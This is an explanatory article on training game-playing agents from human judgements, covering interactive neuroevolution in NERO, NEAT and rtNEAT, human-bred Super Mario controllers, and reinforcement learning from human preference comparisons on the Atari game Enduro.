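# How human preferences shape the behaviour of game-playing agents

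## What does it mean to train an agent by human preference?

Training an agent by human preference means teaching a computer program to act by having people judge its behaviour, instead of writing a formula for success. Researchers have developed the method largely on games, in two separate fields. In evolutionary computation, people choose which programs will "reproduce", much as a pigeon breeder chooses birds. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, people may say which of two short recordings of play is better, and a second program learns from their answers how to score the first one's play. The judges need not be good players or programmers, but they must be able to recognise the behaviour they want.

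### Agents, policies and networks

In Enduro, a 1983 racing game for the Atari 2600, the player drives along a road full of other cars and makes progress by overtaking them. An agent is a program that plays in the human player's place. At each step *t*, it receives an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as the latest frames on the screen, and responds with an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as steering left or accelerating. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the agent's policy, and training the agent means changing that policy.

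The policy is usually a neural network, which *Player-AI Interaction* (Zhu, Risi and colleagues, 2021) defines as a set of nodes and the connections that carry information between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and each node combines the numbers that reach it according to these weights. The network's output numbers determine the action. In the car-racing experiments described in *Neuroevolution in Games*, a survey by Risi and Togelius (2014), the inputs were sensor readings, such as the distance to the nearest object in a given direction, and the outputs were steering and acceleration or braking. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A person cannot easily work out what an evolved network does by looking at it, as Risi and Togelius point out, so a judge has to watch the car drive.

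### Why some goals resist a formula

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both usually start from a formula. Evolutionary search uses a fitness function, which gives each candidate network a single number after a trial, such as the number of cars it overtook. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which gives the agent a number at every step, so the agent might earn one point when it passes a car and nothing in between. If the aim is to do well at Enduro, the game already supplies what either formula needs. Risi and Togelius recommend using plain game scores where they suffice, because an agent can only get a high score by playing well, whereas designers' composite formulas sometimes leave loopholes. Players can run up the score in some games without making progress, so this reasoning does not always hold, but it is a fair description of overtaking in Enduro.

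Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained an Enduro agent to keep alongside the other cars instead of passing them. Anyone who watches a few seconds of driving can tell whether the agent is doing this. To write the goal as a rule, a programmer would first need code that finds the cars in the picture. The programmer would then have to decide whether half a car's length counts as level, and what the agent should do on an empty road or with one car just ahead and another just behind. A rule that rewards every step spent near another car might also reward an agent that keeps bumping into one. Christiano and colleagues give this as the general difficulty with simple hand-written rewards, since the agent optimises the formula but its behaviour often fails to satisfy the person who wrote it.

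"Drive stylishly" is a hard goal to define by measurements, because people who agree that a particular drive was stylish may disagree about which measurements made it so. According to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, human guidance is useful when the desired behaviour has many aspects, or when it depends on believability or aesthetic values.

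Risi and Togelius describe racing experiments in which researchers put style into numbers. Agapitos and colleagues picked several measurable characteristics of driving and evolved sets of drivers that looked different from one another and still drove well. But someone had to choose the characteristics and decide how much each should count. Adding several measures into one total tends to let some of them dominate the search. A more careful alternative is to map the trade-offs by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on one measure without losing on another. Someone still has to pick the driver they like from the resulting collection.

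### The two learning loops

Evolution works on a population, such as a hundred neural networks with random weights. Each network drives for a minute, and the fitness function scores it. The search program then replaces the low scorers with offspring of the high scorers, made by copying the weights of one parent or mixing those of two (crossover) and changing a few at random (mutation). The cycle repeats, typically for hundreds or thousands of generations according to Risi and Togelius. Evolving neural networks this way is called neuroevolution. Some versions, such as NEAT, vary the network's connections as well as its weights. The search requires only some way of telling which networks to keep, so it works without an explanation of why a network drove well.

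Reinforcement learning usually improves a single policy. The agent acts, the reward function returns a number *r<sub>t</sub>*, and after a stretch of play the learning algorithm adjusts the weights. In the methods that Christiano and colleagues used, it makes actions more probable if more reward than expected followed them, and less probable if less did. The quantity to maximise is a discounted sum,

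*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where γ is a number a little below 1, so that early reward counts for more than late reward. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. Because later rewards are in the sum, an action can get credit for its consequences. Pulling out from behind a car earns nothing, but the point that follows makes pulling out more likely next time.

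An agent can learn Enduro from the game's own score only if it sometimes overtakes another car, because until it earns a point it has very little to learn from. Christiano and colleagues note that random driving seldom gets past another car, which makes the game hard to learn this way.

Evolution and reinforcement learning need different kinds of feedback. Evolution can work with one verdict on each candidate's whole performance, or even just a list of which candidates to keep. Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step of the agent's experience, which Christiano and colleagues estimate at hundreds or thousands of hours. Both are hard for a person to provide. Even with evolution, watching a hundred networks drive for a minute each in every one of 500 generations would take more than 800 hours.

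### Where the human signal enters

The most direct method is to let a person do the selecting. The person clicks on their favourites from a handful of candidates on the screen, and those become the parents of the next generation. A player breeding Enduro drivers would watch perhaps a dozen short drives and keep the drivers that stayed near other cars. The person replaces the fitness function, while mutation and crossover remain automatic. The person's patience limits how long this can continue. According to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a lone user may lose interest after 10 to 20 generations if nothing interesting has appeared, which is a small fraction of an ordinary evolutionary run.

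Games can also collect players' choices without asking for them. In Galactic Arms Race, a multiplayer space game that went online in 2009, the program counted how often players fired each of their weapons and made new weapons by mutating the popular ones. These counts are easy to collect but are presumably a noisy measure of preference, since a player may fire a weapon only because it is the least bad of the three on board.

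A person can instead leave the selecting to the program and adjust what it selects for. Suppose that the fitness of a driver is

*F* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (distance covered) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (collisions) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × (time spent near another car).

The designer has written the three measures, and the user sets the coefficients *w*, which may be negative. (These reward weights are separate from the weights inside the network.) In NERO, a 2005 game whose players train teams of robots for battle, the coefficients are sliders on the screen. The user changes the formula before selection, and moving a slider once affects every candidate from then on, which is far less work than inspecting each one. However, the user can ask only for things that the designer thought to measure. If *F* had no third term, the user could not use the sliders to ask for a car that keeps level.

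A natural way to start training a reinforcement learning agent by human preference is to have a person supply the reward. A trainer watches the agent play and presses a button for good or bad, and the learning algorithm treats each press as it would treat points from the game. Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm from live human feedback in 2011, and MacGlashan and colleagues took a similar approach in 2017. Christiano and colleagues object that both systems learn only during episodes in which the trainer is giving feedback, which for Atari games would mean thousands of hours of attention. TAMER, introduced by Knox and Stone in 2009, partly avoids this problem by learning a reward function from the trainer's signals, but on much simpler tasks.

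Training by comparison makes the person's influence on the agent less direct. In the 2017 Atari work, a person watches two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. These judgements are stored, and a second network, the reward model, learns from them to give the preferred clips a higher total reward. The reward model then replaces the game's score and rewards the agent at every step, including those no human sees. Christiano and colleagues describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. This separation lets a small number of judgements guide the agent through much more play than a person could review. It also means that the agent maximises the reward model's estimate of what the person likes, which is only an approximation.

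Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics and for goals that have no agreed measure. This is a reason to ask for comparisons, even though a mark out of ten would seem to carry more information. A rater who gives a drive seven out of ten has to remember what seven meant an hour ago, but can choose between two drives on the same screen without relying on that memory.

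All these signals differ from demonstration, in which the person takes the controls and performs the task. A learning program can copy the demonstrated actions (imitation learning) or try to work out which reward function would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Recordings of people can also guide evolution. Risi and Togelius discuss work in which van Hoorn and colleagues evolved racing drivers partly for their similarity to recorded human driving. Demonstration would be reasonable for keeping level in Enduro, since most people could manage it with a joystick and some practice. It is not reasonable when the agent's body is unlike a human one or the desired play is beyond the demonstrator's skill. A judge can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged simulated robot without knowing how to work its joints. But a demonstration provides an example of the right behaviour, while a judge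 can only respond to what the agent has already done.

### From Biomorphs to Atari

Breeding by eye on a computer goes back to Biomorphs, a program without agents that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book on how cumulative selection can produce complexity. Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, recalls that in the first version nine numerical genes together controlled the growth of a branching figure. The parent appeared in the middle of the screen, surrounded by fourteen offspring whose genes had been altered by small additions or subtractions. The user clicked on one of the offspring, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen of its own. After enough rounds, the figures might look like insects or flowers.

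Bullock (2006) points out in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that Dawkins's program was unusual in requiring the user to apply selection by hand, which standard evolutionary algorithms do automatically. Artists normally both make things and choose among them, but here the person only chose from what the computer generated at random. Artists adopted this method, and Bullock's examples include the far more elaborate images that Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s.

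Biomorphs also showed early on that the result depends on more than the person choosing. When Dawkins raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding genes for symmetry and for repeated body segments, users could breed a much wider range of shapes, even though their tastes had not changed. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found that random mutation produces some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that it strongly favours simple ones. Similarly, when someone breeds game agents, their choices matter, but the encoding of the network and the kinds of mutation probably determine which agents they can choose from.

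In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) defined the approach as evolutionary computation that optimises systems using subjective human evaluation, and surveyed applications from music and industrial design to the fitting of hearing aids. Players of Creatures, a commercial game of the mid-1990s, had already bred and taught virtual pets with neural networks for brains. Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues presented in 2008, let visitors breed pictures and build on one another's results. In 2016, Sørensen, Olsen and Risi had people breed behaviours for Super Mario.

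In their work on Atari, Christiano and colleagues cite both the Picbreeder paper and the Super Mario study as examples of optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. This link to the evolutionary tradition takes up only part of one sentence. They credit their basic approach to Akrour and colleagues, who had learned rewards from human preferences on much smaller problems in 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking questions to Wilson and colleagues (2012). Both sources belong to reinforcement learning, so the Atari method looks more like a separate answer to the same problem than a descendant of Biomorphs. One change Christiano and colleagues made from Akrour's work was to have people compare short clips instead of whole runs. This let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

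## How can a player train neural networks that evolve during play?

When a NERO player moves a slider, the robots need to change their behaviour within a minute or two, or the player cannot tell whether the slider did anything. The usual form of evolution is too slow for this, and it replaces the whole population at once. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) avoids both problems by adapting NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002. A topology is the layout of a network's nodes and connections.

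### How NEAT grows a network

Many methods before NEAT fixed the network's layout in advance and evolved only the weights. If the layout is too small, no set of weights will produce the desired behaviour, and if it is too large, the search has to tune many unnecessary weights. NEAT starts every network with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Mutations then add nodes and connections, which survive if they improve the network's performance.

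The genome of a NEAT network is mainly a list of connections. Each entry, or gene, records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a serial number. A mutation can connect two unconnected nodes or insert a new node into an existing connection. Suppose a mutation inserts a node into a connection of weight 0.7 that runs from a sensor to the steering output. NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones, one of weight 1 from the sensor to the new node and one of weight 0.7 from the new node to the output. The signal reaching the output changes only slightly, so the agent behaves much as before. But the new node is nonlinear (its output is not proportional to its input), and later mutations can attach other connections to it.

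Crossover becomes difficult once the parents have different layouts, because it is not obvious which of their connections correspond. NEAT uses the serial numbers, or historical markings, to match them. The program keeps a single counter for the whole population and gives each new connection the next number, except that identical mutations in the same generation share a number. Offspring inherit the numbers unchanged. Two genes with the same number therefore represent the same piece of structure, and NEAT can line up any two genomes without analysing the networks.

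In an example from Stanley and colleagues, the first parent has genes 1 to 5 and 8, and the second has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Genes 1 to 5 match, and for each of them the child takes either one parent's version at random or the average of the two weights. Genes 6 to 10 each occur in only one parent, and the child takes them from the fitter parent, or from both if the parents are equally fit.

A network that has just gained a node usually performs worse at first, because nothing has tuned its new weights. Small networks also improve faster than large ones. In open competition, most new structures would disappear before they had a chance to be useful. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures the distance between two genomes as

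δ = *c*<sub>1</sub>*E*/*N* + *c*<sub>2</sub>*D*/*N* + *c*<sub>3</sub>*W*

where *W* is the average difference in weight between matching genes, *D* counts the unmatched genes that fall within the range of the other parent's numbers, and *E* counts those beyond it. *N* is the size of the larger genome, but can be set to 1 for small ones. The constants *c* decide how much each term matters, and in NERO they were 1, 1 and 0.4. The two parents above have *D* = 3 (genes 6, 7 and 8) and *E* = 2 (genes 9 and 10). If their matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, and *N* is 1, then δ = 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2. NERO's starting threshold was 4, so these two would belong to different species. The program raises or lowers the threshold in steps of 0.3 to keep the number of species near four.

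NEAT also divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so a species' share of the next generation depends on its average fitness and not on its size. If a population of 50 contains two species with average fitness 6 and 4, the first gets 30 offspring and the second gets 20, even if the second has only three members. This gives a promising new layout a few generations to tune its weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the method in 2002 by removing the markings, the species and the minimal starting networks in turn, and found that NEAT needed all of them.

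### Replacing one robot at a time

Replacing a whole generation at once would look odd in a game, because every robot would change its behaviour at the same instant and then stay the same until the next generation. The real-time version of NEAT, rtNEAT, instead replaces one agent every few ticks of the game's clock.

It first divides every agent's fitness by the size of its species and removes the agent with the lowest result. If it used the undivided fitness, it would keep deleting new layouts as soon as they appeared. It then recalculates the species averages and picks one species to supply the parents, with probability

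Pr(*k*) = *F<sub>k</sub>* / *F*<sub>total</sub>

where *F<sub>k</sub>* is the average fitness of species *k* and *F*<sub>total</sub> is the sum of these averages. Over many replacements, each species gets about as many offspring as it would in ordinary NEAT. The program crosses two members of the chosen species, mutates the child and installs it in the game. In NERO the robot's body stays and only its network changes. After every five replacements, the program sorts the whole population into species again.

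An agent must have played for some minimum time before rtNEAT may remove it, since a robot that has only just set off has had no chance to show what it can do. This limits how fast evolution can run. If *m* is the minimum time, *n* the time between replacements and |*P*| the size of the population, the fraction of agents that are too young to remove settles at

*I* = *m* / (|*P*| × *n*)

NERO has 50 robots, replaces one every 20 ticks, and requires a robot to live at least 500 ticks before it can be judged. The fraction of robots too young to be judged is therefore *I* = 500 / (50 × 20) = 0.5. Replacing a robot every 10 ticks would give *I* = 1, so no robot would live long enough to be judged. Stanley and colleagues recommend choosing *I* first and having the program calculate *n*, the number of ticks between replacements.

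They also argued in 2005 that evolution suited games better than the reinforcement learning of the time. Reinforcement learners explored by occasionally taking random actions, which would look inexplicable to a player. A robot in NERO keeps the same network for as long as that network survives, so it behaves consistently, and the variety comes from differences between robots.

### What the player controls

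NERO stands for NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives. Stanley proposed it at a conference on game development in 2003, and a team of more than 30 student volunteers built it. *Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and colleagues, 2006) reports that the first version came out in June 2005 and that people had downloaded the game more than 50,000 times by the following year.

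A robot senses its surroundings from its own point of view. Its radar divides the circle around it into slices, and each slice gives a stronger signal the closer an enemy is. Rangefinders measure the distance to walls and other objects in several directions. One sensor shows whether an enemy is straight ahead, and others show where the nearest enemy's bullets are going. The network's three outputs control turning left or right, moving forwards or backwards, and firing. A script, rather than the network, aims the gun at the enemy nearest to the robot's heading, up to 30 metres away. The designers added it because they found that aiming took too long to evolve and that robots firing in all directions were unpleasant to watch.

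Players train their robots in an enclosed field where they can place walls, flags, stationary enemies, rotating gun turrets, and moving turrets. The robots start from a fixed area, which Stanley and colleagues call the factory, and return there when their time is up. A new network can take control of a robot only after the robot returns to the factory, so it cannot score well just because the robot was already beside the target.

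The sliders set how much the game rewards or punishes things like approaching enemies, hitting targets, getting hit, following friends and spreading out. The game measures these in different units, so it converts each measurement to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the population's average. It then multiplies each Z-score by its slider's value and adds up the results.

In an example with invented numbers, the player sets "approach enemy" to 0.8 and "hit target" to 0.4. The robots get 20 metres closer to the enemy on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and score 4 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Robot A gets 30 metres closer and scores 5 hits. Robot B gets no closer and scores 3 hits.

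| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score for approaching | (30 − 20) / 10 = +1.0 | (0 − 20) / 10 = −2.0 |
| Z-score for hits | (5 − 4) / 2 = +0.5 | (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5 |
| Fitness with approach at +0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = **1.0** | −1.6 − 0.2 = **−1.8** |
| Fitness with approach at −0.8 | −0.8 + 0.2 = **−0.6** | 1.6 − 0.2 = **1.4** |

The last row shows what happens when the player drags the slider from "approach" to "avoid". Neither robot has learned anything, but B, which was close to being removed, is now one of the most likely parents. A population nearly always includes some robots like B. *Interactive Neuroevolution* explains that even when most robots charge at the enemy, a few stand still, wander about or run away, and that their offspring take over within a few reproductions after the change. When Stanley and colleagues made this change in a population that had settled on seeking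 the enemy, the robots evolved to avoid it.

The change affects a robot's fitness gradually, because fitness is a running average over the robot's outings. After each outing, NERO moves the stored value halfway towards the new score. If all the robots behave exactly as before, A's stored fitness falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then to −0.2. B's rises from −1.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.6, so B overtakes A on its second outing after the change.

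Z-scores also make the fitness relative, so "approach" in effect means "approach more than the others do". Once almost every robot reaches the enemy, a difference of one metre may count for as much as ten metres did at the start.

Players can use sliders to state preferences only about features that the designers chose in advance, so someone who likes the way one robot moves has no slider for that. Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011) mention in *Human-Assisted Neuroevolution Through Shaping, Advice and Examples* that NERO players can also punish unwanted behaviour directly by lowering its fitness, which is closer to selecting robots by watching them.

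Training exercises give the player a less obvious way to shape the robots' behaviour. If the player uses both the "approach" and "avoid getting hit" sliders and sets up a turret that sprays bullets in one direction, the robots learn to run round it and attack from behind, even though no slider describes that manoeuvre. Players usually build up to such skills in stages, starting with one turret, then adding a second, then walls, and then moving turrets.

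### What the robots learned

In ten runs by Stanley and colleagues, 90% of the robots learned to run to a stationary enemy in an average of 99.7 seconds, starting from random networks. The standard deviation was 44.5 seconds, and the researchers judged success partly by eye. By adding walls one at a time, players bred robots that could get through a maze, and through other mazes that they had not trained on. The robots followed whatever wall stood between them and the enemy until they came to a gap, without planning a route. In one of the mazes, one species took the right-hand route while the others went left.

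In another exercise, the robots had learned to reach a flag through the shorter of two hallways. A player then took control of an enemy, stood it in that hallway and shot the robots as they came. Within two minutes they were using the other hallway.

The best-known surprise came when players trained robots to avoid the enemy. Players used a joystick to drive an enemy robot at the team, and the game penalised any robot that let it come too close. The robots learned to run away backwards, which kept the enemy in front of them, where they could still see and shoot it. The players were pleased, but the robots would have evolved the same behaviour even if the players had found it ridiculous.

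*Interactive Neuroevolution* describes other tactics that nobody had planned. Some teams split into groups of three that approached, fired at the same enemy and retreated together, which is an established principle in military training. Such surprises are part of the game's appeal, but they did not help it commercially. The February 2026 lecture slides for *Interactive Neuroevolution* report that engineers and game designers loved the approach but management did not, partly because managers found the lack of control over the outcome frightening.

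### Which training wins battles?

Once the player is satisfied, the robots stop learning and 20 of them fight another player's team. Five hits destroy a robot, and the team with the most survivors wins. The sliders have no effect during the battle, so the player has to guess in advance which behaviours will be useful.

The programmers who built NERO held the first tournament in 2004. In ten battles, a team trained to chase the enemy won six, lost three and drew one against a team trained to run away backwards. The retreating team did well when it reached a corner in time to line up with its backs to the wall and shoot the chasers as they arrived.

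A trainer produced the winning team after watching these battles closely. Chases tended to end at the edge of the field, where robots that had learned to attack from behind could not get behind an enemy standing against a wall. The trainer therefore placed a turret against a wall and let the robots practise on it. They learned to hover nearby, fire when the turret turned away and back off when it turned towards them. This team beat the chasers in all ten battles. The networks also differed, as one would expect with NEAT. The simplest successful chaser had no nodes between its inputs and outputs, while every successful wall-fighter had at least two.

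A much larger test followed in 2011, when Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun taught an online course on artificial intelligence that was open to anyone. Students could train a NERO team as an optional assignment, and the organisers ran a round-robin tournament among the 156 teams submitted. (The slides for *Interactive Neuroevolution* give the number as 159.) *Interactive Neuroevolution* reports that the best team won 137 matches, the next won 130, two teams won 126 each, and the next three won 125, 124 and 123. If each team met every other team once, the winner took about 88% of its matches.

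In a 2015 analysis of the tournament, Karpov, Johnson and Miikkulainen sorted the teams by what their robots did in various situations and found ten main strategies. None was clearly more successful than the others, and how well a team carried out its strategy mattered more than which one it had. Among the best teams there were also circles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so no single score per team could predict all three results. This is good for the game, because there is probably no perfect team to copy. It also means that a player cannot find slider settings that are always best, because the right training depends on the opponent.

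The tournament shows that many people could train competent teams, and that some were much better at it than others. It did not measure how much the human guidance contributed, because it included no teams that had evolved without guidance.

### Does human help beat evolution alone?

Karpov and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 16 first-year university students who had already used neuroevolution in a game. Working in OpenNERO, an open-source successor to NERO, the students had to produce agents for three tasks: reaching a target behind a wall, catching a target moving quickly in a circle, and collecting four targets placed behind two walls. Each student used scripting, which meant writing the whole behaviour as if-then rules without evolution, and one of three ways of helping evolution, assigned at random.

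Students who gave advice wrote short rules in the same language, such as "if there is a wall on the left, turn right". The program turned each rule into a small piece of network and added it to the evolving networks. *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents* (Yong, Stanley and colleagues, 2006) had introduced this technique, which fits NEAT well because NEAT already adds nodes and connections. Evolution can keep the added piece, change it or use it for something else. In one experiment, the robots had advice for going round the right side of a wall. When the goal moved so that the left side was better, evolution quickly reversed the turn and kept the rest of the structure.

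To give examples, students drove an agent with the keyboard. The program cut the recorded path into segments of ten steps and trained each network to follow them, and offspring inherited the resulting weights. The third method, shaping, meant changing the environment during training, for instance by removing obstacles or slowing the target, and did not include NERO's sliders. The students had up to 30 minutes for each combination of task and method. For comparison, the researchers ran evolution without human help 30 times on each task.

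Examples worked best for getting round the wall. Every student who used them solved the task sooner than evolution alone did, while scripting, advice and shaping all did worse than evolution alone. This makes sense because the task calls for one specific path, which a person can easily demonstrate.

Advice ranked first on the moving target, and again everyone who used it succeeded. Heading the target off is easy to state as a general rule. Scripting failed completely even though it used the same language, perhaps because evolution could repair faulty advice but not a faulty script. Shaping also failed. An agent can catch a slow target by chasing it, but this does not prepare it for a fast one, which it has to intercept.

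Shaping was the best way to train agents to collect the four targets. Students could remove all but the first, wait until the agents had learned to reach it, and then put the others back one by one.

The evidence against scripting is fairly good, since scripting accounts for 44 of the 88 attempts and did worse than unaided evolution on every task. The evidence for the individual kinds of help is much weaker. Only three students tried advice on the moving target, five tried examples on the wall and six tried shaping on the four targets, and the analysis left out each student's first attempt, so the real numbers may be even smaller. With three kinds of help and such small groups, one kind could beat unaided evolution on a given task partly by luck. However, the comparison favoured unaided evolution, which ran without graphics, four or five times faster than on screen, while the students' 30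 minutes included time spent writing rules, driving agents and thinking.

The students' ratings were a poor guide to which methods worked. They rated examples highest, followed by scripting, shaping and advice, but Karpov and colleagues suspect that the ratings largely reflect how easy and enjoyable each method was. The researchers had also already defined the students' goal with a formula that gave one point for each target reached. The study therefore measured how well people can help evolution reach a given goal, not how well they can specify the goal themselves.

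## How do people breed Super Mario behaviours?

In their 2016 study of Super Mario, Sørensen, Olsen and Risi let participants choose the goal. The participants did not need to know how to program or how the networks worked.

### What the network controls

The game was a version of Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, 2013) describes a series of competitions that used the clone to compare game-playing programs. The game generates levels at random and fills them with enemies, coins and power-ups. Mario can be small, big, or big and able to shoot fireballs.

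In a student seminar paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms for Controllers in Games*, Mautschke (2019) explains how Sørensen, Olsen and Risi connected a neural network to the game. Nine inputs describe a three-by-three grid of squares around Mario, using a number between −1 and 1 for what each square contains. Four more give the angle and distance to the two nearest enemies, and the last two show whether Mario can jump and whether he is on the ground. The six outputs correspond to the up, down, left, right, jump and fire buttons. The program presses a button when that button's output exceeds 0.5. If the outputs for left and right both exceed 0.5, it presses the one with the higher output.

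This is a small network. With all 15 inputs connected directly to all six outputs, it would have 90 connections.

The grid also covers only the squares next to Mario, while a player watching a recording can see a pit coming from half a screen away. The enemy inputs have a longer range, so it should be easier to breed a Mario who reacts to enemies than one who prepares for a difficult jump. None of the inputs shows whether Mario has fireballs, so a player could not breed a Mario who shoots when he can and jumps on enemies when he can't, except by luck or through some indirect cue.

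### One generation of breeding

Each generation starts with the controllers playing the game on their own. The player then sees nine short looping recordings and chooses a favourite, and NEAT produces new controllers from it.

This example, with invented weights, shows what a mutation might look like to the player. Only two connections lead to the jump button. One has a weight of 1.2 and comes from the square in front of Mario, an input that is 1 if there is an obstacle there and 0 otherwise. The other has a weight of −0.4 and comes from the "can jump" input, which is 1 if Mario can jump and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the weighted inputs and passes the sum *s* through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), which is above 0.5 whenever *s* is positive. In one of the offspring, a mutation changes the "can jump" weight from −0.4 to 0.3.

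| Situation | Parent | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe ahead, Mario on the ground | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8: jumps | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5: jumps |
| Pipe ahead, Mario in the air | 1.2: keeps holding the button | 1.2: keeps holding the button |
| Nothing ahead, Mario on the ground | −0.4: does not jump | 0.3: jumps |

The parent runs along the ground and jumps over pipes, while the offspring hops the whole way. If both get equally far, a fitness function that measures distance scores them the same, but a person can tell them apart at once.

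Suppose the player wants Mario to kill every enemy, a goal Mautschke mentions among those participants tried to achieve. Mario kills most enemies by landing on them, and the hopping Mario will sometimes do this by accident, so the player picks him. Most of his offspring will probably hop too, though one might run the wrong way and another might stand still. A few generations later, a mutation might connect the jump button to the distance of the nearest enemy, so that Mario hops mainly when an enemy is close. The player then picks that Mario and continues breeding from him.

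A formula that counted kills could also have favoured the hopping Mario, but only if he happened to land on an enemy. A person can give credit for a near miss. If one Mario jumps at an enemy and falls just short while the other eight ignore it, the formula gives all nine a score of zero, but the player still knows to choose the one that jumped.

When the player chooses a single favourite, all new variation in the offspring has to come from mutation, because there is no second parent to cross it with. If a system lets the player choose two or more, NEAT can combine them. Crossing a Mario who jumps over pits well with one who attacks enemies might produce a Mario who does both, or one who does neither.

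### How much can the player control?

Nine candidates are few by the standards of evolutionary search. Suppose that one mutated offspring in fifty has the change that the player is hoping for. The chance of finding at least one among nine is

1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.17

so the player would see one about every six generations. Among 100 offspring, the chance would be about 0.87. Since a lone user may give up after 10 to 20 generations, there might be only two or three such opportunities in a whole session, and the player has to notice them.

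The choices also contain little information. Picking one recording out of nine gives the program at most log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty generations add up to at most about 63 bits, less than one bit for each of the 90 connections. As with Dawkins's biomorphs, the player cannot specify the result in any detail.

This is an argument for keeping the network small. A grid of seven squares by seven would let Mario react to pits and platforms much earlier, but would give the network 55 inputs and up to 330 direct connections. Mautschke also describes an experiment without human selection that tried grids of three, five and seven squares across. This was feasible because the experiment tested 100 controllers on 25 levels in each of 1,000 generations, making 2.5 million attempts at a level, compared with the 180 that a person sees by watching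 nine recordings in each of 20 generations.

### Did the users do as well as a formula?

Sørensen, Olsen and Risi compared controllers that people bred in a user test with controllers evolved under a conventional fitness function. They report that the two groups did equally well in distance travelled. The two-page companion paper, *Interactive Super Mario Bros Evolution* (2016), also describes their performance as similar. Mautschke, however, reports that both methods improved the controllers significantly but the interactive one did slightly better.

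The researchers' wording is the better guide. If the users' controllers did get slightly further on average, the researchers evidently did not think the gap was large enough to claim that human selection did better. Getting equally far is still impressive, since at least some of the participants had goals other than distance.

One plausible reason is that moving forward helps with almost any goal in Super Mario. A Mario who stays at the start meets few enemies, finds few coins and is boring to watch. People who never thought about distance may still have selected for it by preferring recordings in which something happened.

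The result doesn't mean that a person can match any automatic search, though. A fair test of the two signals would give both the same number of candidates and generations. A fair test of the two methods as people would really use them would give the computer far more, because an automatic search can run all night. Human selection could easily match the automatic search in the first test and lose in the second.

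Distance is also an odd way to judge a method meant to let people ask for other things. It does rule out the worry that people would breed amusing but incompetent Marios, but it cannot show whether someone who wanted a coin collector got one.

### Did they get what they wanted?

Sørensen, Olsen and Risi present variety as the main benefit of their method. They report that participants produced controllers with very diverse behaviours, and argue that this would be difficult with automated approaches.

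People with different tastes would be expected to breed different Marios, but separate runs would also drift apart if a program picked one of the nine recordings at random each time, because each run would build on different mutations. A convincing test would compare the behaviours people bred with those produced by random picking over the same number of generations. If the human results varied more, or were better at something recognisable, people's choices would explain the difference.

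Variety also doesn't show that users can control what they breed. Mautschke writes that users tried to make Mario kill all the enemies or collect all the coins, which leaves open how often they succeeded. A person might start out wanting a coin collector, see a Mario who bounces along backwards, and decide to breed that instead. Such discoveries may be the whole point of a toy or an art program, but a game designer who needs a particular character needs more control. To measure control, researchers could have participants write down their goal before they start, and then ask strangers to match the finished recordings to the goals.

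Coins are a hard case because the network's view is narrow. Even if one of the grid's values stands for a coin, the network receives it only when the coin is right next to Mario. Suppose one of the nine Marios jumps at a pipe and happens to collect three coins above it. The player, who can see the coins, reasonably takes this for coin collecting and selects it, but the network may have responded only to the pipe. Both explanations fit the recording from this level, and the player could distinguish them only at a pipe with no coins above it.

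Testing whether a bred behaviour is what it looks like therefore requires new levels. Infinite Mario can generate as many as anyone wants, but watching them takes time. If the player wanted to see each of the nine controllers on 25 levels, as in the automatic experiment, every generation would require 225 recordings. The player could instead breed on one level and check only the favourites on others, or change the level every generation. Changing the level makes it harder to tell whether Mario has improved or the level has become easier.

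People can also write some of these goals into a fitness function. In *Optimizing Mario Adventures in a Constrained Environment* (2023), a system called MarioNE uses NEAT with a fitness function that rewards collecting coins, covering distance and finishing quickly. A program with access to the game can easily count coins and dead enemies. For a single clear goal like "collect all the coins", a fitness function is probably the better tool, since a program can count coins on thousands of levels and a person would get tired.

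The case for breeding is stronger for goals like "move in a funny way" or "play like a nervous beginner". The Mario AI Championship had separate tracks for playing well and playing like a human, so researchers working with this game already treated skill and style as different problems. The 2016 study shows that people with very little technical knowledge can pursue such goals, but it gives much weaker evidence that they can reliably reach them.

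### From single behaviours to combined skills

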